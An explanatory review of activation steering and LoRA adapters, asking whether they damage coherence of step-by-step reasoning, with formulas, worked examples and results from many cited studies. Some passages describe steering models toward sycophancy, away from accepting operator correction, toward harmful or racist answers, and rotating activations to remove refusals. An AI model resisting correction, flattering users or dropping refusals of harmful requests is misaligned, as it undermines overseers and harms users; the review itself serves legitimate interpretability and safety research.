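# Whether steered or fine-tuned language models stay coherent when they reason step by step, and how to test it

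## What steering and weight adapters change, and what coherence means

A language model is a neural network that continues a text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers often want to change a trained model's behavior, for example to make it flatter users less, without retraining it from scratch. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) sorts the methods for doing this by what they change. Prompting changes the input. Fine-tuning changes the weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Activation steering keeps the weights fixed and changes the activations, the intermediate results the model computes as it runs.

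Steering and fine-tuning both change a model's internals, and either can leave it repeating itself, losing track of the question or arguing badly. Most of the evidence of this damage comes from open models of roughly 1 to 70 billion parameters, because steering requires access to a model's internals. A result from a 7-billion-parameter model may not hold for a much larger one.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

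A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 has 32 layers and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers. At each position, a layer brings in information from earlier tokens and then processes the result further. After the final layer, as Braun (2025) explains in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, the model turns the last vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, selects one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

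A layer does not replace the vector that it receives. It adds its own output to it, and the running total at each token position is the residual stream, the place where *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) and much later work intervene. In symbols, the stream after layer k is

h(k+1) = h(k) + F(h(k)),

where F is whatever the layer computes. Anything added halfway up therefore stays in the sum. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) follows an added vector αv to the top of the stack, where the stream equals h + αv + R(α). Here h is the stream at the point of the push, and R(α) collects the outputs of all the later layers, which now work from a changed input. Each layer rescales its input to a standard size before using it, so R(α) stays bounded however large α becomes. The term αv has no such bound. With a strong enough push, the final vector points almost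 entirely along v, whatever the prompt was.

### Steering with a vector

The basic steering update is

x' = x + αv,

where x is the residual stream at some layer and token position, v is the steering vector and α is the steering strength. The sign of α sets the direction of the push and its size sets the force. The method rests on the idea that a trait such as sentiment or refusal corresponds to a direction in activation space. Braun judges this almost certainly false as a claim about all traits, but well supported as an approximation for some.

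The usual recipe for v is Contrastive Activation Addition, or CAA, which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. They took multiple-choice questions with two options, one showing a behaviour and one showing its opposite. Each question went through the model twice, once with the letter of each option appended. They recorded the residual stream at the position of that letter, subtracted one recording from the other and averaged over all N pairs:

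v = (1/N) Σ (h⁺ − h⁻).

The two versions of a question differ by a single token, so most of what they share cancels. Steering adds the vector at every token position after the user's prompt.

The effects can be large. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, steering raised the average probability of answers that accept correction by an operator from 0.57 to 0.83 at α = +1, and lowered it to 0.45 at α = −1. For sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the probability was 0.63 without steering and fell in both directions, to 0.60 at α = +1 and 0.56 at α = −1. The sycophancy vector worked better in free text. When a user proposed eating only dessert at every meal, the 7-billion-parameter model's reply called this a great idea at α = 2 and warned about sugar at α = −2. Both GPT-4 and human readers judged the writing to be worse at larger multipliers, and the team kept to small ones.

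*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out a weakness in the CAA formula, which does not account for how much of the behaviour is already present. A model on the verge of refusing is steered by the same amount as one that is nowhere near refusing.

### How hard is a push?

The number α is a poor measure of steering strength on its own. The norm (length) of the residual stream usually grows from layer to layer, by about 4.5% per layer in GPT-2 XL, so a push that is large relative to the stream in an early layer may be small in a late one. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports that the norm also grows with model size. The size of the push also depends on the length of v, which varies with how researchers scale it. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports coefficients of 8 to 14 for a Llama model and 200 to 1,200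 for a Gemma model under the same protocol, and attributes most of the gap to scaling conventions.

What does allow comparison is the size of the push relative to the usual size of the activation. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, defines this relative strength as

η = |α| · ‖v‖ / r,

where ‖v‖ is the norm of the steering vector and r is the average norm of the unsteered residual stream at that layer. Some figures from *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of a Qwen vision-language model, make this concrete. At the layers it steered, the stream had a norm of about 244 to 391 and the steering vectors had norms of 33 to 59. Setting α = 1 therefore meant a push of about one-seventh of the usual norm. A push of a full norm would have been some seven times larger than any contrast in the data, and the study avoided it on the expectation that the text would fall apart.

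Raj divides by an average norm, whereas *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) scales the push to the norm of each token's own activation. The two methods agree only where norms hardly vary. According to *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026), this is a fair assumption for the middle and later layers of Llama and Qwen models, but a poor one for Gemma. Equal η also does not guarantee equal effect. Raj still had to choose the layer separately for each model, because steering worked best around the middle of the Llama and Mistral models and distinctly later in Qwen2.5.

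### Weight adapters

A weight adapter is a small trained change to a model's weights that leaves the originals stored as they were. The standard example is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. A layer contains large matrices of weights. LoRA replaces one such matrix W with

W' = W + BA,

where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, and together they hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many. Training adjusts only A and B. B starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect until training gives it one. Afterwards the developer can fold BA into W, which costs nothing in speed, and subtract it again later. (LoRA has a scaling constant that is also written α. It has nothing to do with steering strength.)

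The important difference from steering is that an adapter's effect depends on the input. The adapter changes the matrix's output from Wx to Wx + BAx, whereas a steering vector adds the same αv for every input. In the simplest case, rank 1, A is a single row a and B is a single column b, so the adapter adds (a·x)b. This is a push along b whose size depends on how far the input lies along a, and it can be strong, zero or reversed. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, fit both methods into one formula, in which steering changes a layer's constant term and LoRA changes the matrix that multiplies the input. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) suggests that adding the same push at every token may limit what a fixed vector can achieve.

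In practice, steering and weight adapters can differ less than the algebra implies, because an adapter that could respond to its input does not always learn to do so to any great extent. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained LoRA adapters on single layers of Gemma 3 12B and examined what each one added at 40 token positions, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. The additions almost always lay along one line. When the team extracted that line and used it as a plain steering vector, it reproduced part of the adapter's effect, though less reliably. The tasks were narrow, such as always taking the risky option or working out which city a code name stands for.

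### Chain of thought

A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) explains that this helps because one pass through the layers does a fixed amount of computation, however hard the question. By writing intermediate results into the text, the model can use them as input to later passes and take as many steps as the problem needs. Many recent models put this reasoning between opening and closing thinking tags, before the answer, so an evaluator can separate the reasoning from the answer automatically.

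A steering vector can disturb a chain of thought both directly and through the text the model has already written. The vector acts on each token as the model generates it, and that token then becomes part of the text the model continues from. Later steps can build on a bad early step or correct it.

### Four things that "coherent" can mean

People call a model's output "coherent" in at least four senses, and an intervention can damage one kind of coherence while leaving the others intact. The invented passages below use this question: "A train leaves at 14:10 and the journey takes 95 minutes. When does it arrive?" The answer is 15:45.

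The text may fail to be fluent, that is, to read as natural language at all:

> The train leaves leaves 14:10 and the the minutes so 95 of arrives arrives the the the.

It may read perfectly well and not stay on the question:

> The train leaves at 14:10. Railways transformed travel in the nineteenth century, and many towns grew up around their stations. A punctual service still matters to commuters today.

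It may stay on the question while its steps do not follow from one another:

> 95 minutes is 1 hour and 35 minutes. One hour after 14:10 is 15:10. Another 35 minutes makes it 15:55. The train arrives at 15:55.

Or every step may be right and the answer may not follow from them:

> 95 minutes is 1 hour and 35 minutes. One hour after 14:10 is 15:10, and 35 minutes after that is 15:45. The train arrives at 16:20.

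Only the first of these looks broken at a glance. The last two would pass most tests of style, and a reader has to do the arithmetic to find the error. Below, "fluency" means only the first property, and "reasoning coherence" means the other three together.

The literature divides these properties differently. Lee and Hockenmaier's survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) uses a narrower definition of "coherence", in which a step is coherent if earlier steps supply what it needs. "Add 42 to 16" is therefore incoherent if no earlier step explains the 42. Errors of logic or arithmetic count as failures of validity instead. Xu and colleagues use a broader measure, utility, which combines fluency, relevance and adherence to the requested format into a single quantity, so it cannot show which of them has failed.

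A correct answer does not show that the reasoning was coherent either. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a benchmark on which the rate of correct answers with invalid reasoning reached 51.8% for olympiad-level mathematics. They also note that "faithfulness" sometimes means logical consistency and sometimes means that the written steps reflect the process inside the model. An answer can follow logically from the written steps even if the model reached it another way.

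### Two ways of scoring

An LLM judge is a language model that scores another model's output against a written scale. In *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026), for instance, the judge rates a chain of thought from 1 to 5 on faithfulness, utility, coherence and factuality. Judges can grade thousands of responses cheaply, but Panickssery and colleagues caution that the scores can shift with the wording of the instructions. The scores also measure only what the scale covers. Raj's judge rated how strongly a response showed the target behaviour, from 0 to 4, not whether it was well argued.

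In teacher-forced scoring, the evaluator feeds the model a fixed text and records the probability it assigns to each next token. Xu and colleagues did this with pairs of prepared answers, one showing a trait and one showing its opposite, and took the log of the ratio of their probabilities as the model's preference. Perplexity, a common measure of fluency, is computed from the same kind of probabilities. The method is exact and repeatable, but it doesn't show what the altered model would write on its own. Raj's interventions had already stayed within a limit on lost accuracy in multiple-choice tests, but when the steered models wrote freely, 12 of 288 matched sets of responses contained one that had not ended after 4,096 tokens.

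### Three views of the damage

There are three views about why these changes make a model less coherent. The first is that more control means less coherence, because a stronger push moves activations further from anything the model met in training, and the later layers process them less and less well. Xu and colleagues found a trade-off of this kind for both vectors and adapters in two models of 7 and 9 billion parameters. The second is that the harm comes from crude design, and a better-chosen direction, layer, moment or strength would avoid most of it. The third is that lasting changes of behaviour belong in the weights, where training can fit the change to the input. Choosing between these views requires knowing whether fluency scores miss damage to reasoning, and what a short test measures when it lets a model reason for a while and then forces an answer. It also requires knowing whether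 longer reasoning repairs a disturbance or compounds it, and whether the written steps still produce the answer once someone has altered the model. Any comparison must also be fair, since a weak vector will look less harmful than a strong adapter whichever view is right.

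## The view that stronger steering must cost coherence

Everyone agrees that a steering vector turned up far enough makes a model produce nonsense. The stronger view is that steering one behaviour also disturbs whatever else the model is computing, so any gain in control brings some loss of coherence, and past a certain strength the loss grows much faster than the gain. If that is right, better engineering can reduce the loss but can't remove it.

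### Linear gain, quadratic cost

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) made the best theoretical case for this view in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*. They studied how behaviour and helpfulness change as the steering strength α grows. Behaviour, B, is the probability that the model responds in the wanted way minus the probability that it responds in the opposite way, so it ranges from −1 to +1. Helpfulness is the probability that the model correctly answers a question unrelated to the steering. For small α, behaviour improves in proportion to α, while helpfulness falls in proportion to α².

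The result rests on three assumptions about the scores that a model computes for possible answers before it turns them into probabilities:

- Steering moves the final activation by a distance proportional to α. This can hold only while α is fairly small.
- Where the steered behaviour is at stake, the movement raises every wanted answer's score relative to every unwanted one, by at least a fixed margin per unit of distance.
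- On unrelated questions, the movement shifts the scores of the likely answers at random, with no tendency to favour the correct one.

The gain follows quickly from the second assumption. Models turn scores into probabilities by exponentiating them, so each extra unit of push multiplies the odds of the wanted behaviour by the same factor. If B₀ is the behaviour without steering, then

B(α) ≥ tanh(gα + artanh B₀),

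where g is the rate of gain. The curve is nearly straight in the middle and flattens as B approaches 1, because a model that almost always behaves as wanted has little left to gain. It also starts slowly if the model almost never shows the behaviour. (The paper's main text and its proof differ by a factor of two in how they build g from the assumptions, which changes the constant but not the shape.)

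The cost takes one more step. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.90 and each of two wrong answers 0.05. The push happens to raise one wrong answer's score by 0.5 relative to the correct answer, and to lower the other's by 0.5. After exponentiation the wrong answers have weights of 0.082 and 0.030. Together they weigh 0.113, up from 0.100. The one that moved up gained more than the other lost, and the same would have happened with the two reversed. For a shift of size s, their combined weight grows by a factor of (eˢ + e⁻ˢ)/2, which is about 1 + s²/2 when s is small. The terms proportional to s cancel and the square remains. Since s grows in proportion to α, helpfulness has a ceiling:

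P(α) ≤ P₀ / (P₀ + (1 − P₀) · c · (1 + k²α²/2)).

P₀ is the probability of a correct answer without steering, k is the typical size of the random shift per unit of α, and c is a constant of at most 1 that allows for slack in the bound. The bound can fail on an individual question because a random shift sometimes favours the correct answer over all the others.

A worked example shows how differently the two curves behave. In experiments on Llama 2 13B, the fitted values of the gain rate ran from about 0.5 to 3, and those of k from 0.33 to 0.66. Take g = 1, k = 0.5 and, for simplicity, c = 1. The model starts out showing the wanted behaviour 25% of the time and answering unrelated questions correctly 90% of the time. Treating both bounds as if they were exact gives:

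| Strength α | Wanted behaviour | Correct on unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 90.0% |
| 1 | 71% | 88.9% |
| 2.5 | 98% | 83.5% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 68.6% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 40.0% |

The first unit of steering strength nearly triples the wanted behaviour and lowers accuracy by about one percentage point. Raising the strength from 5 to 10 produces no further gain in the behaviour and lowers accuracy by almost 29 points. If anything, the square law underestimates the harm from strong steering. With the two wrong answers above and α = 10, the exact factor is about 74, where the approximation gives 13.5, and the probability of the correct answer falls to roughly 11%.

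The measured curves had much the same shapes. Wolf and colleagues steered the base and chat versions of Llama 2 13B towards or away from harmful and racist responses. They measured helpfulness on three subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. Helpfulness peaked near α = 0 and fell on both sides towards 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. Performance on a coding test also peaked near zero. At α = 2.5, behaviour had already changed from negative to positive, while helpfulness had not fallen far.

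The theory's constants are less convincing than the curve shapes it predicts. When the team estimated the gain rate from the model's activations instead of fitting it to the behaviour curves, they got 0.1 to 0.4, entirely below the fitted range. The theory therefore describes measured curves better than it predicts how much steering a new model will tolerate.

In step-by-step reasoning, the concern is that small losses multiply over many tokens, because the probability of a whole written answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If steering takes 1% off the probability of each token in a 200-token solution, the probability of that exact solution falls to about 13% of what it was. This figure overstates the danger, since a chain of thought can reach the right answer through many different wordings. The formal guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − 2N/T, where N is the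 number of tokens in the answer and T is the number of likely candidates at each step, typically about ten. That bound is zero or negative for answers of five tokens or more, so the multiplication argument is only a reasonable intuition when applied to a chain of thought.

The predicted loss of helpfulness depends entirely on the random shifts. Wolf and colleagues measured these shifts across the ten most likely answers to unrelated questions and found a roughly bell-shaped distribution whose width grew in proportion to α. But they had not designed their vectors to leave unrelated questions unaffected. A vector that left the relative scores of unrelated answers unchanged would have k = 0, and the ceiling would not fall. The theorem shows that steering reduces helpfulness when it shifts those scores, but not that all useful steering must shift them. Wolf and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning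 may avoid the loss because it takes many small steps and accounts for several behaviours.

### A cost without random shifts

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* arrives at a quadratic cost by a different route, which makes the view harder to dismiss. It measures cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability that a model gives to the next token, so a higher value means worse prediction. A perfectly trained model sits at the bottom of a valley in this quantity. Any push moves it up the side, and near the bottom of a smooth valley the height grows with the square of the distance:

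ΔCE(α) ≈ ½Vα².

V measures how unevenly the push affects different tokens. It is zero only if the push favours no token over any other, in which case the push would not steer the model. The paper concludes that steering "necessarily degrades global performance".

The proof concerns a very simplified model, in which every token belongs to exactly one concept. Experiments on eleven real language models, from 9 million to 8 billion parameters, showed the predicted U-shape around zero, followed by a plateau once the steering outweighed the effect of the prompt. As α grew, the probability of most concept-related tokens rose, peaked and then fell, leaving a few to dominate. With α at 200 and joy as the target, the most likely next tokens included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". The paper describes a usable range of α before this collapse onto a few tokens, and suggests choosing a value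 within it that keeps the loss of quality under a fixed limit.

This result is weaker evidence about coherence than the word "degrades" suggests. The experiments measured cross-entropy on ordinary web text. A model steered towards joy predicts such text less well partly because most web text isn't joyful, so some of the increase in cross-entropy comes from the change the developer intended. Worse prediction of web text also doesn't show that the model argues less well.

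Xu and colleagues found a similarly shaped trade-off for vectors, adapters and direct changes to a few weights. Preference for the target rose linearly at first and then levelled off, while utility was highest near zero strength and declined from there. They suggest that strong interventions move activations outside their usual range, and a formula based on this explanation fit the data closely, with R² above 0.95 in most settings. However, the formula has several adjustable constants on each side of zero, so the close fit is only weak evidence for the explanation. They also left complex reasoning largely unexplored.

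### Steered models answering exam questions

In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) had steered models reason before answering. They tested Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. The user types a request such as "be funny", and the tool generates some texts that fit the request and some that don't. It compares the two sets using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many separate features. It picks the features that best distinguish the two sets and assigns them new values, which the model uses as it runs.

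The team took three questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, for a total of 171, and wrote 14 requests for behaviours such as being professional, concise, humorous, empathetic or misleading. Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B answered with a chain of thought under four conditions: no request, the request in the prompt, Auto Steer, and the prompt request and Auto Steer together. Each model gave 9,576 responses, and GPT-4o-mini scored their behaviour and coherence on five-point scales.

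| | No request | Prompt | Auto Steer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 8B** | | | | |
| Behaviour | 2.78 | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.86 |
| Coherence | 4.57 | 4.63 | 2.24 | 2.52 |
| Accuracy | 64.1% | 66.2% | 46.3% | 52.9% |
| **Llama 70B** | | | | |
| Behaviour | 3.09 | 3.11 | 3.57 | 3.33 |
| Coherence | 4.95 | 4.95 | 3.89 | 4.41 |
| Accuracy | 85.5% | 86.9% | 73.4% | 79.0% |

Compared with prompting, Auto Steer lowered the smaller model's accuracy by about 20 percentage points and halved its coherence score. It lowered the larger model's accuracy by 13.5 points and its coherence score by about a fifth. Prompting lowered neither measure, but it also had very little effect on behaviour, raising the 70B model's behaviour score by only 0.02.

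The effects of steering varied widely between behaviours, which the averages don't show. Exam questions already call for a professional, analytical and technical manner, and the models scored about 4 to 5 on those traits without being asked, so steering could add little, and it did only modest damage. With Auto Steer, the 8B model still got about 61% of answers right when asked to be concise, diplomatic or persuasive. Behaviour scores for humorous, emotional, empathetic and motivational answers started at about 1 and typically rose to between 4 and 5 under steering. But the 8B model's accuracy fell to 32.2% for humorous and 33.3% for emotional, with coherence at 1.4 and 1.8. Its accuracy was lowest when it was asked to be educational, at 24.7%, with coherence at 1.7. The 70B model was 62.0% accurate on the educational request, but its accuracy fell to 36.3% when steered to be motivational.

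The trade-off view would predict this contrast, since the largest changes in behaviour came with the largest losses. Sprejer and colleagues attribute the losses to the steering mechanism rather than the behaviours, because prompts asking for the same behaviours did not cause them. The comparison between behaviours is imperfect because Auto Steer chooses its own feature values for each request and may have steered more strongly towards humour than towards concision.

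One result in the table counts against the simplest version of the view. On the 8B model, adding a prompt to Auto Steer produced more of the requested behaviour than Auto Steer alone, and also raised coherence and accuracy. On the "educational" request, accuracy recovered from 24.7% to 50.9%. If stronger control itself reduced coherence, adding the prompt should have lowered it. The loss of coherence seems more likely to come from disturbing the activations, and a prompt can supply some of the control without that disturbance.

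Across individual responses, coherence and accuracy had a correlation of 0.302 on the 8B model and 0.307 on the 70B model. Responses with coherence near 1 were right 30–35% of the time, and those scoring 5 were right 70–90% of the time. Sprejer and colleagues take this as a sign that steering disrupts the computation behind accurate reasoning as well as the surface of the text. The correlation is modest, though, since a linear relation with coherence accounts for only about 9% of the variation in accuracy (0.3 squared). The judge's scale was also drawn from work on grading written discourse and measures whether ideas are clear, linked and well organised, so a tidy solution with an arithmetic slip could score 5.

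Part of the correlation may come from the scoring rules. A response with no valid answer tag counted as wrong, and the team found that missing tags went strongly with incoherent text. Missing tags may therefore account for some of the lost accuracy. If 30% of the steered 8B responses had lacked a tag, and the rest had been exactly as accurate as prompted ones, overall accuracy would have been 0.70 × 66.2%, or 46.3%, which matches the observed figure. On the 70B model, about 15.5% of responses would have to lack a tag to explain the whole drop this way. These shares are hypothetical, and a model that can't finish its answer is certainly impaired. But the accuracy figure doesn't distinguish failing to state an answer from reasoning to a wrong one.

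The paper's abstract calls the trade-off "fundamental", but its conclusion leaves open whether the problem lies in feature steering generally or in particular implementations and settings. The more cautious wording is right, because the study covers only one commercial tool at its default strength, on one benchmark and one family of models. A default that was too strong would produce the same results. It might also explain why steering harmed the 8B model more than the 70B, if the default was effectively stronger for the smaller model.

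### Turning up the strength

Showing that stronger steering reduces coherence requires measuring coherence at several strengths. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) did this for Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly large and recent model, in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*. They built vectors from the difference in activations between a fine-tuned copy of the model and the original, and added them at the first 16 of the model's 64 layers. A judge then rated the coherence of the responses to 313 prompts from 0 to 100, and scores above 50 counted as a pass.

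| Strength α | Responses that passed | Mean coherence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 313 of 313 | 94.05 |
| 3 | 63 of 313 | 26.43 |
| 5 | 4 of 313 | 4.30 |

The standard for coherence was lenient, since even a clear refusal to answer could pass. At α = 3, one response opened with the same formatting marker four times. The drop in coherence looks somewhat steeper than a square law. If unsteered text scored 100, the 6-point loss at α = 1 would predict a 54-point loss at α = 3, but the actual loss was 74 points. Three measurements on a bounded scale can't establish the shape of the curve, but they show that a small increase in steering strength can turn a harmless effect into a ruinous one.

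In a control experiment on the same model, Cao and colleagues again used α = 3, but with vectors from a different fine-tuned copy and only in layers 22 to 25. All 313 responses passed, so the table does not show a general limit on α. Because the vectors and the layers both changed, we can't tell from this comparison which mattered more.

*Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) avoids that problem by measuring steering strength relative to the usual norm of the residual stream. The task was to shift a model's prose between calm and storm. The study tested eight strengths, from 5% to 50% of the norm, at each of 28 layers. Strong steering in the middle layers worked best, and coherence fell as strength increased. This supports the view more directly than a single sweep does, because the settings that steered best also reduced coherence.

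The loss of coherence also depends on the direction of steering. *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that pushing Qwen2.5-7B into an extreme persona broke its coherence earlier and more abruptly than pushing it towards neutral behaviour. A loss that depended only on α² would not produce this difference, because it would be the same for α = 2 and α = −2.

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) covers the widest range of behaviours. It steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15 towards 50 targets, including personality traits, writing styles, misaligned behaviours and famous people, with coefficients from 1 to 20. As the coefficient increased, expression of the target rose to a peak at a low to moderate strength and then declined, while coherence and relevance to the question fell throughout. Past the peak, stronger steering reduced both coherence and the target behaviour,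 so it no longer traded one for the other. In the theory of Wolf and colleagues, the behaviour levels off near its maximum instead of declining, because the theory includes only the balance between wanted and unwanted answers and leaves out text that is neither.

Averaged over all trials, coherence was 49.3 out of 100 under steering and about 88 under prompting. Relevance was 44.0 under steering, compared with 78.6 for prompted Llama 3.1 8B and 82.4 for prompted GPT-4.1. These averages probably understate how coherent and relevant steered output can be, because they may include trials with high coefficients that no developer would choose. Steering's success also varied widely by task. On personality traits, it scored 90.8 for trait expression, slightly above the 87.9 from prompting the same Llama model. On famous people, it scored 51.4 against 89.1 for prompting, perhaps because a vector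 can shift a model's manner but can't supply facts about, for example, Marie Curie's life.

Bas and Novak also varied the number of examples used to build each vector. For a vegan persona, vectors built from few examples worked best at low coefficients, while those built from more examples kept improving as the coefficient rose and collapsed later. The model, layer and behaviour stayed the same, so the strength at which coherence breaks down depends partly on how well researchers have estimated the vector. Constrained steering also tries to avoid needless disruption. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026), for instance, seeks the least disruptive intervention that still reaches a set target.

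## The view that better-designed steering avoids the damage

The choice of layer, direction and examples affects how soon a steered model's coherence breaks down. The second view builds on this and holds that steering does harm for two avoidable reasons: it pushes activations to values they never take in normal use, and it is applied to tokens that don't need it. A method that avoided both should change the behaviour without affecting the reasoning.

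### Activations the model never produces

The activations a model produces on real text seem to fill only a small part of the space of possible activations, often called the activation manifold. Training adjusted the later layers to work on activations from this region, so they may handle others badly. Adding a steering vector may move an activation outside the region. According to *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), a steered activation can drift in norm or direction, and the drift appears in the text as higher perplexity and repetition.

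Xu and colleagues assumed this explanation in the formula they fitted. A direct test is to move steered activations back towards the normal region and see whether the text improves. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) did this on an 8-billion-parameter Llama base model, using a diffusion model (a network that turns noisy data into realistic data) to clean up each activation after steering. An LLM judge scored the text on fluency and on how strongly it expressed the target concept. The clean-up improved the trade-off between the two.

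*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) instead tested an architecture whose later layers can discard the parts of an activation that don't fit. Under steering, the model's fluency fell more slowly than an ordinary transformer's, and its peak concept score was higher, at about 0.23 against 0.18. Both results fit the off-distribution explanation, though they measured fluency rather than reasoning.

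### Rotating instead of adding

*Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) rotates activations instead of adding a vector to them. To see the problem with addition, suppose activations have only two coordinates, and the first measures the wanted behaviour. One token has the activation (−3, 4), with a norm of 5. Adding 10 to the first coordinate gives (7, 4), which points towards the behaviour but is 61% longer. In a later layer, where norms are larger, a token has the activation (−30, 40). The same addition gives (−20, 40), which still points away from the behaviour.

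Rotating both activations until they lie 30° from the first axis turns them into (4.3, 2.5) and (43, 25). Both point the same way, and their norms are still 5 and 50. The developer sets an angle, which means the same thing in every layer, instead of a coefficient that has to suit each layer's norm.

Real activations have thousands of coordinates, so the method picks a plane and rotates only the part of the activation that lies in it:

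h' = h − p + ‖p‖(b₁ cos θ + b₂ sin θ).

Here p is the projection of h onto the plane, b₁ and b₂ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the plane, and θ is the target angle. The formula replaces p with a vector of the same length at angle θ. Vu and Nguyen worked mainly on refusal. They set b₁ to the average difference between activations on harmful and harmless instructions, and derived b₂ from how this difference varies across layers. They used the same plane for the whole model.

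They compared this fixed plane with one that changes from token to token, spanned by the refusal direction and the current activation. Plain addition of the refusal direction moves activations within this second plane. For each plane, they rotated activations to angles around the full circle and measured the perplexity of the resulting text under the unsteered model.

| Model | Unsteered | Fixed plane, mean (highest) | Changing plane, mean (highest) |
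|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 3.6 | 2.9 (4.0) | 5.6 (56.7) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.6 | 2.1 (2.7) | 4.8 (33.5) |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 3.2 | 3.2 (6.0) | 3.6 (13.0) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 15.0 | 8.8 (17.2) | 3.7 (33.7) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.9 | 9.4 (15.7) | 15.3 (62.2) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.2 | 2.2 (2.3) | 8.3 (35.1) |

The fixed plane avoided the extreme perplexity values. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) points out that repetitive text can have low perplexity, so the low average for Llama 3.2 3B in the changing plane is not evidence of good text. Averages below the unsteered figure do not show that steering improved the writing either, because Vu and Nguyen found that harmful answers had lower perplexity than refusals.

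Rotation preserves the norm in both planes, so norm preservation can't explain the gap between them. The formula suggests a simpler reason. When the plane contains h, the projection p is all of h, so no part of the activation is left outside the plane, where it would stay unchanged. At θ = 0 the method replaces the whole activation with a vector along the refusal direction, whatever the prompt was. In the fixed plane it can alter only two coordinates out of thousands, which will usually be a much smaller change. The benchmark results fit this explanation, since accuracy in the changing plane returned to normal only near 90°, where rotation removes the refusal component and leaves the rest of the activation almost unchanged.

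A smaller push may also steer less. Vu and Nguyen compared rotation with addition, and the two scored identically on one standard measure of harmful compliance on all six models, where scores ranged from 62.5% to 87.5%. But that comparison used the changing plane, while the good perplexity figures come from the fixed plane, so the results don't show better fluency at equal behaviour change. Gemma 2 9B had the steadiest perplexity in the fixed plane and also showed the weakest steering effect. When *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* tested the method on the same model, the model kept its benchmark accuracy, but the steering succeeded less than 10% of the time.

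Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Selective Steering*, offer better evidence that design matters. They retested Angular Steering on eight models of 1 to 9 billion parameters and found frequent perplexity spikes, especially in the smallest. They say the spikes occur because the formula doesn't preserve the norm, but the formula as printed does preserve it, because it replaces p with a vector of equal length in the same plane. They then rotated only in layers where harmful and harmless instructions lie, on average, on opposite sides of zero along the refusal direction. This removed every spike above their limit. On Qwen2.5 1.5B it also raised steering success to 74.0%, compared with 13.5% for standard Angular Steering. Stability improved along with control, so weaker steering can't explain the added stability. The choice of layers may not be the only cause, however, since their method also turns activations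 by a set angle instead of to a set angle.

Keeping the norm exactly constant isn't always best. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* rotated activations in seven models, of 1 to 70 billion parameters, to a fixed cosine with the steering direction and then varied only the norm. At a cosine of 0.7, increasing the norm by 20% gave the lowest perplexity of the four norms tested in all seven models. It reduced perplexity by as much as 1.8-fold, with little change in the steering effect. One possible reason is that rotation at constant norm shrinks the part of the activation perpendicular to the steering direction. At a cosine of 0.7, that part has 71% of the activation's original norm, compared with 86% when the total norm grows by 20%. Plain addition of the steering vector doesn't shrink it at all.

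### Putting a price on each direction

Rotation still treats a change in one direction as no worse than an equal change in another. COAST, the method that *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* introduces, gives each direction its own price. It scales the activation h and the steering direction d to length 1 and looks for a new activation x that solves

minimise (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h), subject to ‖x‖ = 1 and d·x = t.

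The constraints keep the norm fixed and set the cosine with the steering direction to a target t. The matrix Σ sets the penalty for changing the activations in each direction. It is the second-moment matrix of the activations, the average of hhᵀ over 100,000 tokens of web text. The penalty is large in directions where activations are usually large and small in directions the model rarely uses.

The method then works in four steps:

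1. Scale the activation to length 1.
2. Rotate it straight towards d until the cosine equals t. This simple rotation is called Slerp.
3. Move among the other points that have the same norm and cosine, in the direction that lowers the total price fastest.
4. Restore the original norm.

Let h = (0, 0.6, 0.8), with d along the first axis and a target of t = 0.6. Slerp gives (0.6, 0.48, 0.64), which shrinks the second and third coordinates in proportion. Suppose changes to the second coordinate carry nine times the penalty of changes to the third. The best solution is then about (0.6, 0.57, 0.56), which changes the third coordinate much more than the second. The total penalty for changing these two coordinates falls from 0.155 to 0.065. The steering is the same in both cases, since the first coordinate is 0.6.

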